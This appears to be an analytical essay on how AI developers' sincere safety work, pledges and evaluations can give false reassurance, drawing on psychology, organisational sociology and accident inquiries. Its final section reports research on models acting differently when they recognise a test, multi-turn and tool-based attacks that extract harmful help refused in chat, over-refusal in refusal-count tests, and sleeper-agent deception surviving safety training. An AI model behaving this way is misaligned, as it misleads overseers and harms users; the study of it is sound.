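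The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, although the two groups' estimates were nearly $8 million apart. In the next experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

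Moore and colleagues found that differences in the agents' financial incentives had no significant effect on their private estimates. Some agents received a fixed fee, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for future business from the client. Even agents on a fixed fee gave estimates that favored their client. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either. However, each experiment had only 56 agents, split among six groups, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The $3 reward was also small, so a larger one might have worked better.

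The reward may also have failed because the volunteers had already read the information while acting as somebody's agent, before they made their private estimates. Kunda cites studies in which pressure to be accurate reduced bias only if it came before people saw the evidence. The lawsuit experiment fits this pattern too. If the same holds in AI, it is too late to remind staff to be objective when they meet to approve a launch.

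Medicine provides evidence on a much larger scale. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often and reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also matched their own results less well. The review's 2012 edition, based on fewer papers, found much the same. Yet sponsored studies did no worse on most items of the standard checklist for bias, and did better on blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment. The difference may come from decisions the checklist doesn't cover, such as which rival treatment to compare a drug with. Part of it could also be innocent, because companies may mostly fund trials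 of drugs they have good reason to think will work, and the review has no evidence about what anyone involved believed.

### Six routes into a safety team

There appears to be no comparable experiment on safety researchers at frontier developers. Some evidence from AI supports parts of the process, and the rest is inference from other fields.

Motivated reasoning may lead a researcher to prefer problems whose solution would help the company ship a product over ones whose solution might show that it shouldn't. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by mid-2024, and found few or none on some approaches, including the safety of many AI systems interacting. The paper doesn't show why these gaps exist. The companies may have thought these approaches less promising,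 or kept some of their work private.

A safety team that wants good news can choose a test likely to provide it, because scores on many common safety benchmarks rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues found. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague studied a similar choice by asking teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name comparable districts. The unions named districts that paid about $700 a year more on average than those the boards named. The evidence from AI shows that convenient tests are available, but the idea that wanting good news leads teams to choose them comes from research outside AI.

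**When to stop looking.** Suppose a model is unsafe and a test wrongly passes it one time in five. A team that accepts the first result will pass the model 20% of the time. A team that reruns the test after each failure, up to twice, because the set-up might have been faulty, will pass it 49% of the time if the runs are independent (1 − 0.8³), even if it carries out every run honestly. This example is based on arithmetic and the theory of stopping that Mele uses. How often safety teams rerun failed tests in this way is unknown.

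A team can become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind if its worried members leave faster than the others. If 50 of a company's 100 researchers think it is reckless, and 30% of them leave each year compared with 10% of the others, about 17 worried researchers and 36 unworried ones will remain after three years. Some departures fit this pattern, including those of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety. But companies don't publish departure rates by opinion, so we can only guess at the size of the effect.

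**Equity and standing.** Employees can have a great deal to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. But shares may buy a person's silence without changing their beliefs, and the volunteers' pay made no clear difference to their private estimates. Standing could matter more, and it can either encourage or discourage self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to believe that his favourite chocolate involves no exploited farmers. He becomes more careful about the evidence if he works for a fair-trade group and would lose credibility by being wrong. A researcher whose reputation depends on finding flaws has the same reason to be careful.

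**Trusted colleagues.** Philosophers recommend having friends and colleagues who will challenge one's beliefs to guard against self-deception. This works best if they don't all want the same answer. If five reviewers each overlook a flaw 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all five will overlook it about once in 400 cases. If they overlook it because they all hope for the same result, all five could miss it close to 30% of the time. The agents' tendency to favour their clients even when they weren't paid to do so suggests that loyalty can produce this kind of shared error, but those agents were volunteers valuing a company.

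### Critics have stakes too

Outside critics are prone to the same biases. A non-profit that raises money by warning of catastrophe would lose donors if the danger proved small, and an academic who has spent ten years calling frontier models unsafe has a position to defend. Organizations that test models may depend on developers for access, which could make them too lenient. People can also be motivated to believe unpleasant things. Mele discusses the jealous husband who decides on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, because he most dreads trusting her mistakenly. Similarly, someone who dreads overlooking a disaster may be too quick to predict one.

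In both experiments with volunteers, the buyers' agents, who had a motive to value the company lower, were at least as far from the professors' figure as the sellers' agents were. A reader who knew only that both sides had a stake could not have worked out which was closer. Unlike most critics, developers decide which tests to run and which results to release, and they have more money at stake. Those are good reasons to want independent tests of their claims, but someone who thinks a particular claim is wrong still has to find the mistake in it.

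### Telling self-deception from honest misjudgment

Honest misjudgment is a mistaken belief that one's work improves safety, when the mistake isn't explained by what one stands to gain. A single mistake rarely shows whether a team was honest or deceiving itself. Over many mistakes, an honest team should err in both directions, while a self-deceiving team should err mostly in favour of launching. Suppose a developer made ten forecasts of how often users would get past its safeguards, and nine were too low and one too high. If each error were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would be too low only about 1% of the time.

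Errors that consistently favor the developer can have an innocent cause, although some people would define safety-washing by them. Testers may underestimate a model's flaws every time because they had two weeks to find them and attackers had a year. The known errors may also be a skewed sample, because the public soon finds out if a developer releases a dangerous model but may never learn that it held back a harmless one. A better test is to compare the same people's errors when their interests differ. If a team underestimates the flaws in its own models but judges a rival's models accurately with the same methods and the same amount of time, its stake in the result is a more likely explanation than its methods.

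It also matters whether the team looked for evidence against its belief. The mistaken developer would presumably have tried rewording if anyone had suggested it, whereas the self-persuaded developer had the results and disregarded them. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to have its own agents attack its defences is an example of looking for such evidence, though a security failure had forced it to act.

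Even with such evidence, outsiders will often misjudge whether a team is deceiving itself. *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a reply to Mele, argues that nobody can establish in practice that his conditions for self-deception are met, so any accusation of it relies on large inferences. It is easier to observe how a team treats welcome results than what it wanted. A team that reruns failed tests to check for faults in the set-up can be expected to rerun some of the passed ones too.

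## Decoupling and organized hypocrisy in AI companies

A company can mislead the public even if none of its employees lie or deceive themselves. Suppose an AI developer publishes a rule that it will test every new model for four weeks before release, and the staff who write the rule mean it. A year later, the launch team promises customers a release date that leaves the testers only nine days. The testers run the tests they can and list the missing ones in an internal report. The communications staff know that testing took place but haven't seen the report, and they announce that the model has been through the company's usual safety process. Customers now believe that the model was tested for the full four weeks.

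Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organization's formal policies and its practice, or between a practice and the goal it should serve. "Organized hypocrisy" is an organization's habit of meeting conflicting demands by talking, deciding and acting inconsistently.

### Policies adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that modern organizations often adopt departments, procedures and official goals because courts, professions and public opinion regard them as proper. Having them brings an organization trust and money, whether or not the work goes any better. One of their examples is that companies set up safety programmes once laws and unions treat them as normal. The usual explanation had been that these structures coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding organizations whose staff broke the rules and whose managers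 never carried out their own decisions.

A general rule often fits a particular case badly, and a manager who enforced it strictly would mostly produce evidence of failure. So managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and collect little information about results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job, which Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". They deny that it is fraudulent, since people who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall.

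They expected decoupling in organizations whose results outsiders find hard to judge, such as schools and research units. An AI developer's customers soon notice if a chatbot is slow or can't write code, but they can't easily tell whether anyone has properly tested its ability to help make biological weapons. This suggests that a developer will monitor its product more closely than its safety procedures.

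The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some support to this view. It is a report card on nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. The index reports that five developers published or updated safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. A company that wrote its framework mainly to look respectable might well omit these things, but one that wanted to bind itself might also omit numbers, because nobody yet knows where to set them.

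### When the policy works and the goal recedes

Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, where nobody carries out the policy, and had missed a more common problem. An organization can carry out its policy faithfully and get no closer to its goal, which Bromley and Powell called means–ends decoupling.

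Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both kinds of decoupling in a random sample of 200 charities around San Francisco. Of these, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first, though what their directors called a strategic plan varied enormously. Some charities lacked the skill or the will to carry out a plan. Others made planning part of their routine but struggled to connect it with their mission.

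Suppose an AI developer's framework requires its testers to try 1,000 risky requests on each model. If they stop at 300 because the launch date has arrived, the developer's practice doesn't match its policy, and an auditor with a checklist would catch it. If they try all 1,000, practice matches policy and the developer would pass the audit, even if criminals could still get past the model's safeguards by rewording their requests, as in the "40% safer" case.

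The testers who finished are doing sincere but ineffective safety work. They kept the company's promise and may be justly proud of how carefully they did it. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help them and could make this problem more common. If a regulator fines developers for every missing test, the developers will run every test on the list, including the useless ones.

Bromley and Powell expected organizations in this position to become more complicated, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals, because they keep trying to monitor activities whose effects are hard to see. For example, a developer whose customers kept misusing its model might order 2,000 requests of the old kind and appoint a committee to review them.

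Applying the idea requires first deciding which goal to judge the work by. Bromley and colleagues mention company recycling, which can reduce waste while doing little for the company's primary goal. Safety work at an AI developer could similarly prevent harm without helping the company sell anything, and it would be unreasonable to call that work ineffective.

Anthropic's limits on military use raise the same difficulty. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final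 decision. Whether that red line worked depends on its aim, since it may have kept a human responsible but done little to keep the model from contributing to mass civilian deaths.

Neither gap reveals a company's motive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent.

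### Talk, decisions and action

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, examined organizations that face demands they can't all meet. For example, the public wants a company to make high profits, provide many jobs and pollute little. Brunsson argued that an organization has three outputs (talk, decisions and products) and can use each to satisfy different people.

He describes a Swedish city that supported many building projects in less than a year, though it could afford only one large one. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The budget a month later left it out and included four other projects, of which the city built only one, a new town hall.

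The same politicians put the school first and then next to last, so they were hardly consistent. But Brunsson adds that an organization can contradict itself without any member doing so, because its departments are partly independent. At an AI developer, policy staff can warn legislators about catastrophe while product staff hurry to release the next model, and both can be sincere. The excuse is weaker for a chief executive, who speaks for the whole company and can usually overrule either department.

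Brunsson also suspected that talking one way makes it easier to act the other way. He thought socialist governments might find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages because their supporters trust what they say. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* introduces the term "reverse coupling" for actions that compensate for ambitious talk by counteracting it. If the same holds for AI, a developer known for its warnings could release a risky model with less protest than one that had never mentioned risk. This is a serious possibility, but the supporting examples come from politics, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI companies.

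The Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Ordinary competition could produce this mismatch without any compensating effect.

Some of what looks like hypocrisy in AI companies is consistent with the conditions they have stated. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A developer that keeps training while its rivals do is therefore acting consistently with that position, but the position also allows it to favour restraint without slowing down until the others agree.

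### What the scorecards measure

The most detailed test of whether AI companies keep their promises covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report what their models can and can't do.

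In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 363 of the 480, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%.

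Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the individual scores, because three companies earned two of the three available points and two others apparently earned one, for a total of 8 points out of 48. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse of a company's products.

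A company may score low even if it did much of what it promised, because it has not published the evidence. The companies had promised to publish information in only one commitment, on public reporting, and a developer may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A company that does 24 of the 30 things but documents only 15 would score 50%, the same as one that does only 15 and documents them all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it fair to expect some public evidence from companies that made public promises.

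High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because several don't make models that generate them and so met the requirement without doing anything. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. They also had no scores from before the commitments, so they couldn't tell which good practices the companies would have followed anyway.

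Interviews give more direct evidence of what happens inside companies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers described gaps between policies, practices and outcomes. They struggled to get attention when everyone was working towards a launch, and to show progress in companies that rewarded measurable results. They lost contacts they relied on in frequent reorganizations, and took personal risks by raising problems. These problems could arise without a manager ordering anyone to ignore ethics. However, the interviews predate today's safety frameworks, and people with frustrating jobs may have been especially willing to talk.

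The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is more recent and harsher. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI, which had scored 83.3% on the White House commitments, received a C. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety.

The two results for OpenAI are compatible, because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had documented a step it promised, while the Index's reviewers judged whether its precautions were good enough. That judgment depends more on how dangerous the reviewers think AI is. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The Future of Life Institute organized that statement, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing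 with the organization that grades it.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

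If those people are right, OpenAI's managers were making everyday decisions that didn't fit its policy, though the company had announced no change to the pledge. Brunsson's account suggests how this could happen without anyone planning to deceive. The pledge appealed to researchers worried about superintelligence, while the managers who allocated computing power had to satisfy teams with products to build.

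It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it never published a schedule. If the computing power it had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, OpenAI promised to use 20 units on the problem by July 2027. At an even 5 units a year, the team should have had about 4 by the time it closed. But using 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the last would also have kept the promise, and the team would then have had less than 1 when it closed. The pledge also covered a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the same 20 units would be only 2% of it.

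OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its wider research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Spreading safety work across a company can be sensible, since a separate team is easy to ignore. But this doesn't explain the rejected requests, and OpenAI appears never to have published how much computing power it gave the problem before or after the team closed. The charge that it broke its promise is therefore plausible but unproven. The complaint that nobody outside the company could check the promise is better supported.

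### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its promise openly. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In later versions, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without similar protections. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

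Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that it was harder than it had hoped to tell from tests when a model becomes dangerous. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023. A promise to pause unilaterally matters only when rivals do not pause. By citing those rivals as a reason to withdraw, Anthropic abandoned the promise in the situation people had valued it for. However, anyone who had read the earlier exception for reckless rivals knew that the promise had limits.

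Anthropic changed the policy openly, and the change probably narrowed the gap between what the policy said and what the company would do. Decoupling would have meant leaving the pledge to pause in the policy with no intention of pausing. Anthropic had published the policy as one it could revise, so revising it arguably didn't break a promise. Yet an employee who had turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge could fairly feel let down, even if everyone at Anthropic had meant it in 2023. The change would look worse if the old version had been about to force a pause, but outsiders can't tell from the policy's text whether it was.

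The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and quotes reviewers who called this a "moving goalpost". It urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest of the nine grades, a B-. Even without the pledge, Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks six months later.

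### Can talk pull practice after it?

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between a company's words and actions on corporate social responsibility (CSR) is not necessarily bad. A company that announces a goal it hasn't reached may give people a reason to move it closer to that goal. If it has to live up to everything it says, it may say very little.

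Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, explain the mechanism with the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and what happens because he said it. A chief executive who announces a new safety policy makes a commitment by speaking. Whether anything changes depends on how employees, customers and critics respond to it, which he can't control. Christensen and colleagues therefore set his sincerity aside. On their account, a pledge made purely for publicity could still improve a company's practice if other people took it seriously.

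There is little evidence that public statements lead companies to act on them. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive told her that such statements act as a "commitment device", according to an Emerald Publishing article promoting her research. Her interviewees know their companies well, but their work includes making these statements, and interviews can't show what would have happened if the statements hadn't been made.

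Aspirational talk can also alienate employees. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability, found that the company's high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, so falling short could look like hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that employees will eventually disengage if a company keeps persuading itself with rhetoric it doesn't live up to.

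Pledges therefore seem most likely to work when people inside and outside the company can hold it to them. Those people need a promise specific enough to check, information about whether it is being kept, and a way to impose consequences if it isn't. OpenAI's pledge specified an amount but came with no schedule or public reporting, and the people best placed to insist on it left. Leike's resignation drew public attention to the shortage of computing power, but by then there was no team to receive more. Anthropic's pledge was public enough for critics to notice immediately when it changed, but they couldn't make the company keep it.

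Employees need protection if they are to do this job. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy. It also recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. To inform outsiders, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

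The spread of safety frameworks is perhaps the best sign that talk has changed practice in AI. Anthropic's framework was new in September 2023, and within three years most leading American developers had one. But by then they also faced new laws, and developers copy each other for many reasons. A fair test would compare companies that made a specific pledge with similar companies that didn't, before and after the announcement, using records of what their staff did, but those records are mostly private.

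## Sincere safety work that gives false reassurance

The mistaken developer in the "40% safer" case neither lied nor fooled itself. Its customers still came away trusting the model too much.

The developer's error was an honest misjudgment, but that doesn't mean the work was good. A tester who misreads a spreadsheet because he is tired makes an honest but careless mistake, and his employer may be right to blame him. Once an outsider has shown the developer that rewording works, staff who keep repeating the figure can no longer excuse it as an honest mistake.

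Useless safety work does most of its harm when people believe in it. Suppose a team spends six months on a filter that blocks nothing dangerous. If the team reports this, the company has lost six months of salaries, and other researchers have learned something. If the team thinks the filter works, the company may drop an older safeguard to save money, or sell the model to a hospital it would otherwise have turned away. The additional harm comes from false reassurance, which is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports.

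### Safety work and the safety of work

Researchers who study accidents in factories and on aircraft met this problem long before AI developers did. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", what an organization does to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. A factory that holds a safety meeting every Monday is doing safety work, whether or not the meetings reduce injuries. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose.

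*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, describes four kinds of safety work that others have distinguished. Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety, and demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the workplace. The critic thinks all four miss the point, which is to help people deal with risk. At an AI developer, writing a system card is mostly demonstrated safety work, while removing weapons instructions from the training data is closer to physical safety work. Only physical safety work directly changes the thing that could hurt somebody, though the other kinds may lead to such changes.

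People can do this work sincerely without knowing what it achieves. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. But abolishing every task that looks ceremonial would be rash. In notes on the researchers' podcast, reproduced by My Podcast Data, one speaker is fairly sure that much of what people do for safety has some effect, "but we don't know which bits".

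### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe how safety work becomes misleading. They call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. The term applies to a particular test on a particular occasion, so the same technique can be informative in one company and blind in another. They looked for examples in the histories of four accidents.

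One example is the failure of two Boeing 787 batteries in January 2013. In 2006 their manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a steel nail through one battery cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. That conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure and the calculation of the risk to the aircraft, which Boeing and the American aviation regulator reviewed without finding the problem. GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for defects, but at settings too coarse to show them.

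In 2010, a pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig correctly indicated that the cement barrier in the well was leaking. After the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, the pressure rose again. They attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", meaning that something was squeezing the pipe from outside, and accepted a reassuring reading from a smaller pipe instead. The well blew out and 11 people died. Unlike GS Yuasa, which needed a better test, the rig's crew already had a good one and needed someone to insist on its result.

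Safety work can destroy knowledge. When the Australian government subsidized home insulation in 2009, officials' concerns about untrained installers appear to have faded over a series of risk workshops and were missing from the finished risk register. Four installers died. Rae and Alexander call this loss of knowledge "retrograde probative amnesia".

Part of Rae and Alexander's definition seems too broad. They require that the activity leave the organization's beliefs about safety unchanged, but a good test of a safe machine may do that too, by confirming what engineers had good reason to expect. It is more useful to ask whether the test could have produced a bad result and whether anyone would have accepted it. Their case studies also can't show that the people involved were honest. To infer people's beliefs from their actions, they had to assume that everyone acted reasonably on what they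 believed, which rules out wilful negligence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The official inquiry, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

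The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. He found that many people had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this assumption had fatally undermined the work. The summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* adds that proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss.

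Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a fault had a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft somewhere in the fleet, the fleet would have a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without such a loss (0.98³⁰). The record is also little help in judging parts that become dangerous with age, and Haddon-Cave later listed neglect of ageing among the faults of military safety cases.

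The Nimrod is an imperfect example of honest misjudgment, because the inquiry called the production of the safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and cynicism is incompatible with sincerity. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe could cause harm without anyone being cynical. An engineer who sincerely believes that an aircraft is safe will tend to treat the paperwork as a record of its safety, and to stop looking for hazards once the record seems complete.

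Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, calls the result "paper safety". His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". This could help a little, because a team asked to write a risk case would find it hard to submit a document that lists no risks. Safety cases are still accepted in several industries, though Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting there was little evidence of how well they work as a tool for regulators.

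### How much a pass should reassure

The false reassurance a test gives can be calculated by comparing how often it passes unsafe systems with how often people think it does. Suppose a new AI model has a 20% chance of being unsafe before any testing. The developer's test passes 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. Customers know the first figure but think the second is only 10%. Out of 1,000 such models, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 180 of the 200 unsafe ones would pass, so a model that passes still has about a 19% chance of being unsafe. Customers who start from the same 20% estimate would put that chance at about 3%.

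| | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test does | 760 | 180 | 180 ÷ 940 = 19.1% |
| What customers believe | 760 | 20 | 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6% |

A pass should lower the customers' estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 19%, but they lower it to about 2.6%. The gap of more than 16 percentage points is the false reassurance. The developer may have reported its result accurately and may share its customers' mistake.

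Customers would also misread a failure. Of the 60 models that fail, 20 (33%) are unsafe, but customers would think 82% were (180 ÷ 220). Trusting a weak test too much can therefore make people too afraid of models that fail, as well as too confident in models that pass.

The harm depends on how people act on their mistaken belief. A hospital that refuses any model with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe would wrongly accept this one. A games company that accepts a chance of up to 25% would have bought it anyway, so the mistaken belief makes no difference to its decision.

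### When people use a safer system more

A safer system can also cause more harm overall if people use it more, even when everyone judges its safety correctly. If the risk per use falls by 30% and use doubles, expected harm rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). Expected harm would fall only if use grew by less than about 43%.

A rise in harm of this kind doesn't prove that the safety work was a mistake. The extra users presumably benefit from the system, and they may have switched from a riskier one. Suppose 100 people used the old version and another 100 used an equally risky rival, with each product causing 100 units of harm. If all 200 people now use the improved version and it causes 140 units, that product's harm has risen by 40 units, but the total for both products has fallen by 60.

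The extra use may have causes other than safety, such as a lower price. Researchers in other fields have looked for a more direct link by studying risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. On his figures, deaths inside cars fell and pedestrian deaths rose. A study of Munich taxis found that those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without.

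Later evidence is mostly against the strong version of this claim. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belt use reduced US road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. A 2019 review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues covered 23 studies of bicycle helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it.

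AI safety measures may resemble flood defences more than seat belts, because they can lead people to use AI more. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that levees encourage people to build on floodplains, so a flood that gets over the levee destroys more. A seat belt rarely gives anyone a reason to make another journey, but a company that believes an AI model is safe can start using it in new departments within days. This is an argument from analogy, and nobody appears to have measured how much more an AI model is used because of a safety claim, or how much harm follows.

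### What current AI tests miss

In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on building evaluations, or "evals", the tests that developers base many of their safety claims on. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice.

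Anthropic criticizes tests that measure safety by counting refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on such a test but would give no help to a person in crisis. Anthropic recommends judging whether an answer makes harm more or less likely, and also counting how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Single-message tests have a different weakness, because people can extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic therefore fails a model if it answers inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. A model that answers 3% of messages inappropriately, independently of one another, would fail about 14% of five-message conversations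 (1 − 0.97⁵). A scammer who learned from each refusal could presumably succeed more often.

Evidence is mixed on how badly single-message tests mislead. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, attacked 15 commercial models. Its success rate ranged from 2% to 65% with single messages, and from 8% to 88% when it could adapt its attack over several messages. The two methods also ranked the models differently. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refused in a single exchange and in longer tasks, and gives an average difference of only about six percentage points. Four models refused more often in the longer tasks, and the other four refused less often. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Both results could be right if a persistent attacker matters more than the length of the exchange.

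A refusal in conversation may also be weak evidence of what a model does when it can act, for example by sending emails or running programs. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports on tests of five models with 2,304 prompts. When the models had tools, they carried out unsafe requests that they had refused in chat, in some cases as many as 66% of them.

Anthropic reported in its 2026 Risk Report that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it, according to a summary in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had already warned in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024 that standard safety training might fail to remove deceptive behaviour from a model and create "a false impression of safety". They had deliberately trained their models to behave deceptively, so the paper did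 not show that ordinary models do so.

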